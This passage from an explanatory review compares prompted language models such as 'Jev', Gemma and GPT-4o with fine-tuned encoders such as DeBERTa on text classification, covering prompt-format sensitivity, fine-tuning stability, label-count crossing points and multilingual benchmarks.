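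Later models have also been affected. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters to separate the demonstrations and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 16 for Llama-3.1-70B and 46 for GPT-4o. With up to ten examples and coded labels, Llama-3.1-8B's score on Banking77 could vary between 20 and 80 per cent, depending on whether a space or a new line separated the examples.

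The best and worst of 30 separator characters are extreme cases. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 per cent across all 30 and fell to 33.0 only with a question mark. Su and colleagues also found that a new line, which most people would use, was one of the best choices, and that naming the separator in the prompt raised average scores. Their results are a better guide to how far a careless set-up can lower scores than to how much scores vary between sensible prompts.

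Some apparent formatting effects, like the one on AG News, are parser failures. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, asked four models the same questions with five instructions for formatting the reply. Scores for Microsoft's Phi-4 varied by 76 points on average, mainly because the parser couldn't read many of its replies. When told to answer in JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually put a code marker in front, and the parser could read only 2.8 per cent of its replies. Scores for Qwen2.5-72B varied by only 2.4 points. Repeating a prompt can also change the answer, as 42 per cent of the prompts produced more than one over five runs.

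Prompt formatting can still change the outcome of a comparison between current models. On CLINC-150, Rafe and Das first gave this-that-model-1.0 each option as a code followed by a description, and it trailed Jev by five points. When they removed the codes, its score rose by 6.8 points and it drew level with Jev. They kept the first layout in their main results because they had chosen it before seeing any scores and didn't want to pick a layout using the test set.

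### Which supervised model to beat

Fine-tuned encoders also differ from one another. Rafe and Das trained two classifiers on each task's labels. One was a simple statistical classifier on sentence vectors from BGE-small, a small encoder. The other was DeBERTa-v3-large, a later and stronger relative of BERT, with all its weights fine-tuned. Jev and Gemma 4 31B had no demonstrations or training on the task.

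| Accuracy, in per cent | BGE-small classifier | DeBERTa-v3-large | Jev | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow decisions | 70.2 | 79.3 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Politeness of a request | 58.0 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Intents (CLINC-150) | 94.8 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 94.2 |

On the first two tasks, zero-shot models matched or beat the small classifier but scored five to seven points below DeBERTa, so a researcher who trained only the small classifier would report that zero-shot models did at least as well as supervised ones. On CLINC-150, Gemma classified one more question correctly than a fine-tuned BERT-base, the 2018 model, and scored about a point below DeBERTa, a gap that could be due to chance.

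The number of examples used to train the baseline can just as easily change which method wins. In the 2008 newsgroup experiments, the program that used no labeled examples beat a naive Bayes classifier trained on ten examples but lost to the same classifier trained on a hundred.

Fine-tuning on few examples can also fail outright, which makes a prompted model look better than it should by comparison. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT 25 times on each of several tasks, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the training examples. In one task, RTE, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy on RTE was 50.9 per cent with the standard recipe, below the 53 per cent from always giving the more common answer, and 67.3 per cent with an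 improved recipe. A prompted model with 60 per cent accuracy would beat the standard recipe by nine points and lose to the improved one by seven.

In the failed runs, the training signal almost vanished before it reached the lower layers of the network, so most of the weights barely changed. Mosbach and colleagues traced this partly to a missing correction in Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. The correction makes the early updates smaller. At step t, it sets the step size to

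α_t = α × √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

where α is the normal step size, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999. The first step is then about a third of the normal size, the tenth about 15 per cent, and the thousandth about 80 per cent. The improved recipe restores this correction and goes through the training data 20 times instead of three.

Small training sets made failed runs more common, mostly because they shortened the training. With 1,000 examples in batches of 16, three passes through the data give fewer than 200 updates. When Mosbach and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have given, only one run failed across three tasks. The models were still less accurate than those trained on all the data, because they had fewer labels to learn from. Runs with smaller versions of BERT didn't fail. A comparison that uses a large encoder, a few hundred labels and one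 training run may therefore reflect a failed run.

### Labels that people disagree about

Some errors are beyond the reach of any method. Suppose 70 per cent of people would call our film review, with its dragging plot and good last twenty minutes, positive and 30 per cent negative. If the site takes its label from one person at random, the best possible classifier answers "positive" and is right 70 per cent of the time. Over a whole test set, the highest expected accuracy is

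ceiling = (1/n) Σ max a(ℓ | xᵢ)

where a(ℓ | xᵢ) is the share of people who would give item i the label ℓ, and the maximum is over the labels. If people agree completely on 60 per cent of the reviews and split 70 to 30 on the rest, the ceiling is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 per cent. Two methods that both score 87 per cent on this test may differ a lot on reviews with a clear answer, but there is almost no room left for the difference to show.

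The rate at which two people agree is usually lower than the highest score a model can reach. In the same example, two random people agree on 58 per cent of the disputed reviews (0.7² + 0.3²) and on 83 per cent of all reviews. A model can therefore score above human agreement without being better than people at the task. A similar gap appears in Rafe and Das's workflow decisions, whose labels were sampled from another AI model's answers. That model agreed with its own other answers 73.5 per cent of the time. Jev and Gemma scored close to that, but the fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 79.3 per cent, so 73.5 was not the limit.

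Taking the majority of several people's labels raises the ceiling, because a majority is more likely than one person to give the more common opinion. With three people per review, the ceiling in the example rises from 88 to 91 per cent. Keeping only the items on which raters agreed raises it further, but also removes the hard cases that a system would meet in use.

Consistent quirks in the labels don't limit a trained model's score in the same way, because the model can learn them. Deußer and colleagues attribute Jev's 58.5 per cent on what appears to be the same emotion corpus to noisy labels, but no encoder could have reached 93.8 per cent if the labels were mostly noise. The hashtags evidently follow patterns that a model can learn from labelled posts but can't work out from the names of six emotions.

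Two methods can also tie because neither does the task well. When Rafe and Das tested whether models could predict which online discussions would turn into personal attacks, a fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 59.2 per cent and Gemma scored 58.8, where guessing would score 50.

### Checking a "matches fine-tuning" claim

- Did the prompted model train on this dataset, or on one with the same labelling conventions? If its training data are secret, are there results on private or newer text?
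- Does the interval for the paired difference exclude every gap large enough to matter?
- How many draws of examples, prompt layouts and repeated runs does the score average over, and how many replies could the parser not read?
- Is the supervised model a strong recent encoder, trained several times with a stable recipe and as many labels as the prompted system used in total?
- How high could any method score on these labels, and are both scores well above guessing?

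## How many labels fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting

Suppose the film site trains its encoder on 50, 200, 500 and 2,000 labelled reviews and gets 70, 84, 88 and 91 per cent of the test reviews right. Plotting these scores against the number of labels gives a learning curve, which usually climbs steeply and then flattens. A zero-shot prompt uses no labels, so its score is a flat line on the same plot. If the prompted model scores 88 per cent, the curve crosses the line at 500 labels. If only accuracy matters, the site should use the prompt when it has fewer than 500 labels and the encoder when it has more. A team that tested only at 200 labels would therefore report that prompting beats fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning wins at 2,000.

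### A prompt's worth in labels

The idea of measuring a prompt's value in labels comes from Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* They compared two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights. One added a new output layer. The other, like PET, turned each input into a sentence with a gap for a word such as "yes" or "no". Both methods improved with more labels, whereas the score of a prompted model that isn't fine-tuned would stay flat. They trained both on sets that grew from 10 examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.

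To get a single number from two curves, they took the range of accuracy that both curves covered, from s₁ to s₂, and averaged the difference in the labels needed to reach each level:

advantage = 1 / (s₂ − s₁) × ∫ (n_layer(s) − n_prompt(s)) ds

Suppose the version with the output layer needs 300 labels to reach 80 per cent and 1,000 to reach 90, while the prompted version needs 100 and 600. The prompt saves 200 labels at 80 per cent and 400 at 90. If both curves are straight between those points, the prompt saves an average of 300 labels over the range.

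On MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth 3,506 ± 536 labels. It was worth 752 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, and 282 on RTE. RTE has the same kind of task as MNLI but is much smaller, which leaves less room for the curves to separate and probably explains part of the twelvefold gap. On WiC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompted version did worse, by the equivalent of 424 labels.

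### Trained models against Jev

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many labels fine-tuned models need to overtake Jev's zero-shot score, which stays constant as labels are added. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and, where possible, 5,000 labels, as well as on the full training set. They also trained a QLoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with 100, 500 and 2,500 labels. Each training run used a different sample of the data, with five runs per size for DeBERTa and three for the adapter.

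A trained model counted as ahead only when the whole 95 per cent interval for its lead over Jev in macro-F1 was above zero. The interval allowed for variation from both the training run and the choice of test items.

| Dataset | Labels to choose from | Jev's macro-F1 | DeBERTa overtakes Jev at | QLoRA adapter overtakes Jev at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 51.4 | 100 to 250 labels | 100 or fewer |
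| Financial news sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 75.2 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types (TREC-6) | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Home-assistant intents (HWU64) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Assistant intents (CLINC150) | 150 | 97.8 | Not with all 14,939 | 500 to 2,500, barely |

With the full CLINC150 training set, DeBERTa was 0.4 points ahead of Jev, with an interval from 0.07 points behind to 0.8 ahead. The adapter also led Jev by 0.4 points, with an interval that only just excluded zero. A simple word-count classifier overtook Jev only on the hate speech dataset, at between 500 and 1,000 labels.

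The gaps at each size are as informative as the crossing points. The next table gives the trained model's macro-F1 minus Jev's, in points.

| Dataset | DeBERTa, 100 labels | DeBERTa, 500 | DeBERTa, 2,500 | Adapter, 100 | Adapter, 500 | Adapter, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | +2.3 | +11.1 | +16.4 | +7.0 | +12.3 | +15.3 |
| Financial news | −10.8 | +7.1 | +10.4 | +8.5 | +10.3 | +12.3 |
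| Question types | −10.7 | −3.6 | +4.4 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +4.7 |
| HWU64 | −62.0 | −20.4 | −5.6 | −2.9 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| CLINC150 | −76.3 | −43.0 | −17.2 | −2.6 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

On the intent datasets, DeBERTa trails the best method by 60 points or more with 100 labels, while the adapter is never more than three points behind Jev. By 2,500 labels, DeBERTa has caught up with the adapter on hate speech and almost caught up on question types.

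These label counts exclude the labels Iqbal and colleagues used to choose each model's settings. They chose settings on a full development set, which for hate speech has 1,921 labelled posts, so by Perez and colleagues' rule the "250-label" DeBERTa used 2,171. Iqbal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, holding out a fifth of each label budget to choose settings and using no labels beyond the budget. DeBERTa's crossing ranges didn't change on any dataset. The adapter no longer overtook Jev on CLINC150, finishing 0.2 points behind with 2,500 labels, but it overtook Jev with slightly fewer labels on question types.

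In the original runs, DeBERTa did worse on CLINC150 with 1,000 labels than with 500. Training went through the data 20 times for sets of up to 500 labels but only five times for most larger ones, so the model got fewer weight updates with 1,000 labels. The repeat removed this drop, raising the score at 1,000 labels from 51.5 to 77.4. Because the repeat changed both the training schedule and the selection method, it is unclear which one helped.

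### Only 3 to 22 options, always with the right one

Every test item in these experiments offered between 3 and 22 options, always including the correct one. For the two intent datasets, Iqbal and colleagues divided the labels into fixed groups of 18 to 22 and offered the group that contained the right answer. They had first tried offering the right label alongside its closest neighbours, but a program that saw only the options could then pick the right label on 97.6 per cent of CLINC150 items.

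A real system would have to choose the group itself. When a simple classifier did this, it picked the wrong group for 6.2 per cent of CLINC150 messages and 7.0 per cent of HWU64 messages. Every model lost five or six points of accuracy, so their ranking stayed the same. On messages sent to the wrong group, where no option was right, Jev's average confidence was above 76 per cent, while DeBERTa's was 42 per cent on CLINC150 and 51 per cent on HWU64.

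Five public English datasets are also too few to predict the crossing point for a new task. More than half of the HWU64 test messages appear in MASSIVE, another public dataset, and every model, trained or not, did worse on the rest. The flat line shows the zero-shot result for one version of one commercial model. With a better zero-shot model, fine-tuning would need more labels to overtake it on every dataset.

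### When the mix of classes changes

A crossing point applies to one mix of classes, and the mix can change after a system is deployed. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank that passes a customer's message to staff whenever its model is less than 90 per cent confident. The bank sets that threshold when one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage four in ten are. Although the model and the wording of each kind of message have not changed, the bank may no longer send the intended share to staff.

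To imitate this, they drew 50 random class mixes centred on the mix in the training data and resampled the test set to match each. They then compared Jev with a DeBERTa trained on the full dataset. Each model kept the confidence threshold that had accepted 80 per cent of the development items. On four of the five datasets, the change hurt the two models about equally, after correcting for the number of tests. On financial news, Jev's calibration error grew by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's, and its error rate on accepted items by 2.5 points more.

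The financial-news result depends heavily on which mixes they drew. Over 2,000 mixes, the extra growth in Jev's calibration error averaged 0.4 points on financial news and at most one point on any dataset. More extreme mixes widened the gap, but the word-count classifier, which is also trained, then deteriorated more than Jev on two datasets. Jev's larger problem existed before the mix changed, when 20.5 per cent of the answers it was confident enough to give on financial news were wrong, against 7.9 per cent for DeBERTa. The averages also hide bad cases, such as one mix that raised Jev's error rate on accepted hate-speech items by 22 points.

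If the new mix is known, there is a standard correction. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales:

p′(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / π(y)

Here π(y) is the old frequency of class y and q(y) the new one. Suppose a model gives a message a 30 per cent chance of being a complaint. If complaints rise from 10 to 40 per cent of messages, the scores become 0.30 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.20 for a complaint and 0.70 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.47 for anything else. Normalising these gives a 72 per cent chance of a complaint.

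When q is unknown, as it usually is, an algorithm called expectation-maximisation can estimate it. The algorithm corrects all the predictions with a guess at q, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. A zero-shot model has no training mix to use as π, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on earlier, unlabelled items. On the shifted test sets, this reduced Jev's average calibration error from 10.7 to 8.9 points on financial news and from 27.1 to 25.4 on hate speech. Using the true class frequencies as π instead made calibration worse, because Jev's own predictions lean towards some classes and the method treated that lean as a change in the mix.

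A correction that also used the labelled development set did much better, reaching 3.8 points on financial news and 7.1 on hate speech. A few hundred labels can therefore be useful even if they are never used to train a classifier.

### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

The flat line is for a prompted model that gets no labels. A fairer comparison at 50 or 500 labels would put those same examples in the prompt, which would give the prompted model its own learning curve.

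*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for training. Its method, T-Few, freezes the 11 billion weights of the instruction-tuned model T0 and learns about a million new parameters that scale the network's activations. On each of nine datasets, T-Few trained on the same number of examples as GPT-3 had received in its prompt (between 20 and 70), though not the same examples. T-Few's average accuracy was 72.4 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for the full-size GPT-3.

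T0 scored 66.9 per cent with no examples, matching GPT-3 before any T-Few training, so the comparison reflects two different models as well as two ways of using examples. Liu, Tam and colleagues had also developed T-Few on the same nine datasets. RAFT is a cleaner test because it has only 50 labelled examples per task and hidden test labels. On RAFT, T-Few scored 75.8 per cent, GPT-3 62.7 and the human baseline 73.5.

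The stronger argument for T-Few was that it used less computation. GPT-3 had to process about 41 examples with every input, which took over 1,000 times as much computation per prediction as T-Few. Even if GPT-3 stored the processed examples for reuse, it would still need about 30 times as much. Training T-Few on a task took about as much computation as 20 GPT-3 predictions.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compares prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. It uses versions that accept up to 80,000 tokens and puts as many as 2,000 examples in the prompt. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat a LoRA adapter trained on the same ones, and on most datasets the adapter never caught up, even with more examples. Training all the weights usually beat prompting eventually, but only with far more examples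 than the prompt could hold. On Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

This looks like the opposite of Iqbal and colleagues' result, where an adapter came within three points of Jev on a version of the same dataset after 100 labels, but the two adapters were set up differently. Bertsch and colleagues replaced the model's output with a classifier over all 151 labels, which had to learn what each output meant, although they started it from the first token of each label's name. Iqbal and colleagues kept the prompt, so their model could still read each option's name and description, and it chose among only 18 or 19 options. Bertsch and colleagues' test sets are also less reliable, because they had only 250 items each, which leaves an uncertainty of nearly four points either way at 90 per cent accuracy.

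Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* that three examples in a prompt matched instruction tuning on 5,000. With more data, tuning kept improving and prompting got worse. The task was mathematics, and another language model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, wrote the problems and solutions. Models of this kind have already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so three worked solutions may mainly have shown them the expected form of the answer. The match at 5,000 is therefore better evidence that the early part of tuning added little than that three examples can teach a lot.

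### What each method learns from the same information

Prompting and fine-tuning can also differ in what a model can do with a fact it is given. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They invented facts, so that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could not already know the answers, and either fine-tuned the model on them or put them in the prompt.

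One dataset had statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another described fictional celebrities. The training data always put the name before the description for one group of celebrities and used both orders for a second group. The test gave descriptions from the first group and asked for the names. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model got nearly all the names right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right because it always preferred names that had been answers during training. The model also did better with the prompt than after fine-tuning on simple logic, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon".

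The advantage was smaller on a richer dataset of 110 invented categories, where facts supported one another. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals there. Neither method did well on categories for which the model had received only one fact. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with longer prompts.

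They largely closed the gap by using prompting to improve fine-tuning. They had a model read the training facts in a prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched or beat prompting in many of the tests. Evidently, the fine-tuned model could store a reversed fact but needed to train on it in that form.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite ranking on made-up languages, whose "sentences" are strings of symbols that follow a hidden grammar. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 example strings, either as training data or in the prompt, and tested whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings that broke the rules. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, though a few models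 did nearly as well with prompting. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the language was similar to the one in the examples.

The results are compatible if the deciding factor is how the test relates to the examples. Ghosh and colleagues tested on new strings of the same kind as the examples. Most text classification is similar, as when a site trains a model on labelled reviews and then uses it to label more reviews. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models could infer consequences that the training text never stated. A bank that wants a model to apply a new written policy is closer to their case, and it may do better to put the policy in the prompt than to fine-tune on it.

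Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the earlier disagreement to unequal set-ups. Some comparisons that favoured fine-tuning, including T-Few's, compared models of different sizes, used unequal numbers of examples or had noisy runs. In some that favoured prompting, the model was fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

### Why the crossing points differ

A prompted model's score without training depends on how clearly the labels' names and descriptions define them. A request to book a flight fits few other intents, and Jev scored 97.8 on CLINC150 without training. The distinction between hate speech and merely offensive speech depends on who labelled the posts. Jev and two other typed models each gave "hate speech" an average probability of at least 44 per cent, but the labellers used it for 31 per cent of posts. A trained model can start to correct that mismatch with only a hundred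 or so labelled posts. On financial news, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41 per cent, while the labellers used it for 60 per cent of sentences.

Le Scao and Rush tested the value of label words by replacing words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so the model could learn what each name meant only from the training examples. On CB, a dataset with just 250 examples, the prompt was worth 90 labels, and the meaningful words accounted for 78 of them. On MNLI, the words accounted for about 150 of 3,506, and the uncertainty was larger than the effect. With thousands of examples, the model could learn the new names, and the rest of the prompt still helped.

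The number of classes matters because the labels are spread across them. A hundred labels leave at least 50 of CLINC150's intents without an example, and 2,500 give about 17 per intent, compared with 833 per class on the three-class tasks. Counting labels per class brings some of the points where DeBERTa overtakes Jev closer together, at about 33 to 83 on hate speech and 39 to 78 on HWU64. But on question types DeBERTa needs 167 to 417 per class, and on CLINC150 about 100 are not enough. Jev scored above 90 on both of those datasets, which left DeBERTa little room to score higher. Iqbal and colleagues can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of Jev's score, because the datasets with the most classes are also among those where Jev did best.

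The learning curve's starting point depends on the model being tuned. Before any training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.9 on CLINC150, only four points below Jev, because it could read the options. DeBERTa's output layer initially had no information about the classes, and fine-tuning on so few examples can be unstable even with a good recipe. Size doesn't fully explain the adapter's early lead, because Le Scao and Rush's prompted RoBERTa also learned faster than the same model with a plain output layer. In Ghosh and colleagues' invented languages, where pretraining gave models no information about the symbols, larger models did better with prompting but not with fine-tuning.

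The larger model is slower on every item it classifies. On Iqbal and colleagues' graphics card, Qwen3.5-4B took 110 to 171 milliseconds per item without an adapter, and DeBERTa took 24 to 56. On hate speech, where DeBERTa had pulled ahead by the time there were 2,500 labels, Qwen with an adapter would save a site some labelling at the start but take more computing time on every post.

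## Text classification: where prompted models match fine-tuned ones

In the previous section, an encoder fine-tuned on at most a few thousand labels overtook Jev's zero-shot score on four of five datasets. This agrees with Bucher and Martini (2024), who concluded that small fine-tuned models still clearly outperformed zero-shot generative models at text classification. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree, but on some tasks a prompted model now does about as well as a classifier trained on thousands of labels.

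### Seven tasks with the same test items

The October 2026 benchmark by Rafe and Das is the most useful comparison because every system answered the same items. Other evaluations of Jev quoted fine-tuned scores from earlier papers or trained a classifier for only one kind of task. Rafe and Das wrote one program that sent every prompted system the same text, question and option descriptions, in the same order. The prompted systems were eight typed decision models, including Jev, and four open generative models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral Small 24B. The options had neutral names (o1, o2 and so on) so that models would judge them by their descriptions.

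The main trained system was DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training set. Those sets are large, with about 15,000 labelled messages for CLINC150 and 10,000 for Banking77. Rafe and Das removed training texts that matched a test item and chose the settings using validation data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The prompted models received no demonstrations. The last column shows the open generative model with the highest test score on each task, and choosing it this way slightly inflates its result.

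| Task | Test items | Options | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Jev | Best open generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents (CLINC150) | 600 | 150 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 94.2 (Gemma 4 31B) |
| Intents (Banking77) | 616 | 77 | 95.0 | 82.1 | 82.5 (Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning first) |
| Emotion in Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 492 | 6 | 75.6 | 60.4 | 60.6 (Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning first) |
| Workflow decisions | 2,000 | 2 to 5 | 79.3 | 73.2 | 74.2 (Gemma 4 31B) |
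| Politeness of a request | 498 | 3 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 68.9 (Mistral Small 24B) |
| Will a discussion turn into a personal attack? | 500 | 2 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 58.8 (Gemma 4 31B) |
| Does this participant hold a position of power? | 500 | 2 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 63.4 (Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning first) |

CLINC150 is the clearest match. DeBERTa classified 572 of the 600 messages correctly and Gemma 565, a difference that was not significant. DeBERTa's true lead could still be about three points if the uncertainty is similar to that for Gemma and Jev on the same messages, where the interval was nearly two points either way. But Gemma used none of the 15,000 labels. An entailment model, the type Yin and colleagues proposed for zero-shot classification in 2019, scored 50.7 on the same messages.

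Jev was four points behind DeBERTa on CLINC150, but in Iqbal and colleagues' experiments no encoder overtook it on that dataset. The number of intents offered explains much of the difference, because a prompted model that no encoder beats on a short list can still lose on the full one. Iqbal and colleagues offered about 20 intents at a time, always including the right one. Rafe and Das gave each model the same 600 messages with 5, 20, 50 and 150 intents. As the list grew, Jev's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 97.5, 95.7 and 91.3 per cent, and Gemma's from 99.5 to 98.0, 96.5 and 94.2.

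On Banking77 and GoEmotions, trained models outscored prompted ones by 12 to 15 points. Rafe and Das beat the prompted models without a large network. Their simple classifier, trained on BGE-small's sentence vectors, scored 93.7 on Banking77, far above Jev and Gemma, and 67.7 on GoEmotions, seven points above Jev. The advantage came mainly from training on labeled data.

The last two rows look like ties, but no system does the task well, as noted earlier for the personal-attack test. That test has only 500 items, so DeBERTa's score of 59.2 is uncertain by about four points either way. The most likely reason for the low scores is that the early messages of a discussion often don't contain the answer, so neither labels nor a better model would help much.

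A poor method of extracting answers could have hidden the match on CLINC150. When Qwen3.6-27B wrote its answers as JSON, it scored 68.3, 27 points behind DeBERTa. The parser rejected 160 of its 600 replies because the model had copied the option's description after its code. When Rafe and Das instead took the same model's answers from the probabilities of the option codes, it scored 91.2.

### Four public benchmarks with GPT-4o and Claude

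*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three older encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each encoder was fine-tuned on the full training set with three random seeds. The few-shot prompts used a fixed set of examples, balanced across the labels. The scores below are macro-F1, in per cent.

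| Dataset | Training labels | Best encoder | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, few-shot | Claude, zero-shot | Claude, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Short film-review texts (SST-2) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

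On IMDB, both prompted models beat every encoder, even without examples. With 12,500 test reviews, the 1.6-point gap is much too large to be sampling noise. But the encoders are from 2018 and 2019, and the newer DeBERTa might have done better. BERT also reads at most 512 tokens, so it would miss the end of a long review. IMDB is an old public dataset, and nobody outside the two companies can check whether its test reviews were in the prompted models' training data. In tests by Deußer and colleagues, the typed model Jev and the open Qwen3.8-27B also scored 96.5 on IMDB.

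The SST-2 result probably favours the encoders, which makes few-shot Claude's tie with BERT more impressive than it looks. Valdes Gonzalez's three splits add up to 67,349 items, the size of SST-2's public training set. That set is mostly phrases cut from longer sentences, so a random split can put one phrase in training and an overlapping one in the test set. A phrase is also harder to judge without the rest of its sentence. On the 872 complete sentences of SST-2's validation set, Deußer and colleagues measured 96.4 per cent for Jev and 95.4 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no training on the task.

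On AG News, the encoders led every prompt by at least three points. The size of the gap is surprising because the dataset has only four topics, few enough for a model to interpret all their names. The gap is smaller on DBPedia, which has 14 topics, but Claude's 98.8 against BERT's 99.4 still means about twice as many errors.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Their developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are not the best that prompting can do. But stronger models don't always close the gap. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 scored 87.9 on AG News without examples, the same as GPT-4o here.

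### Turkish reviews and the neutral class

*Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with six zero-shot prompted ones on 6,367 Turkish shopping reviews, which two annotators had labelled negative, neutral or positive. The researchers fine-tuned BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, on about 5,100 of the reviews and tested it on the other 1,274, where it got 83.7 per cent right. The prompted models were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered every item, got 77.3 per cent, which was also below the 79.6 per cent of a simple classifier trained on word counts.

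Nearly all of the difference came from the neutral reviews. BERTurk recognised 61 per cent of them, Qwen3-32B 31 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 16 per cent. Llama labelled 70 per cent of them positive. One review labelled neutral calls the quality average and advises buyers to order a larger size because the item runs small. Another annotator could reasonably have labelled it negative. A model given only the word "neutral" cannot infer where the two annotators set the boundary for that label.

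Karakaş and Şimşek then left out the neutral reviews, and the prompted models appeared to catch up.

| Accuracy, in per cent | All reviews | Positive and negative reviews only |
|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 83.7 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.3 | 90.8 |
| Magibu-11B, a Turkish model | 72.4 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 86.8 |

The scores in the second column come from the original answers, in which every model could choose "neutral", and that choice counts as an error on these reviews. The column therefore does not show that Qwen3-32B matches BERTurk at telling praise from complaint. When BERTurk chose positive or negative, it was right about 99 per cent of the time, so nearly all of its errors were clear reviews that it had called neutral. Magibu-11B hardly ever answered "neutral", so it rarely made this error. A fair two-way test would offer every model only "positive" and "negative".

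Preprocessing may also have hurt the prompted models. Karakaş and Şimşek lowercased the reviews and removed numbers, special characters and stop words. They fine-tuned BERTurk on text in that form, but the prompted models had learned from ordinary writing.

*Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) also compared models in Turkish, on predicting the star ratings that customers gave with their reviews. BERTurk predicted the exact rating only 66 per cent of the time, mostly because it confused one star with two and four with five. GPT-4 did about as well. The paper reports that Gemini Pro classified every review correctly. Skill is an unlikely explanation, since customers don't agree on what separates four stars from five. Exposure to the reviews during training, or a very small test sample, would explain the result better.

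### Arabic and other languages

Zero-shot scores in English may not carry over to other languages. Deußer and colleagues had Jev sort sentences into seven topics in 205 language varieties. It got 91 to 92 per cent right in its best languages but only 19.6 per cent in Santali written in the Ol Chiki script, where guessing would get about 14 per cent. When Jev had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 90.5 per cent in English and between 33.8 and 70.3 per cent in 16 African languages.

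The broadest test of prompted models outside English is in Arabic. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer et al., 2026) tested 67 systems zero-shot on 43 tasks, including sentiment, intents, moderation and exam questions. Gemma 4 31B had the highest average across several metrics, 71.8, and the newer of two Jev versions averaged 69.2. On questions available in both Modern Standard Arabic and a dialect, the newer Jev scored 0.4 to 7.9 points lower on the dialect version, depending on the dataset. None of the 67 systems was a classifier trained on the tasks, so the results don't show whether prompted models match fine-tuned ones.

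### Biomedical articles

Large models might suit scientific articles, since judging them takes background knowledge. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tested this on 15 collections of abstracts about drugs. The task was to decide whether an article belonged in a systematic review, a survey of all the relevant evidence on a question. Relevant articles are often rare, so the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as lowering the threshold lets in more articles. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of relevant articles.

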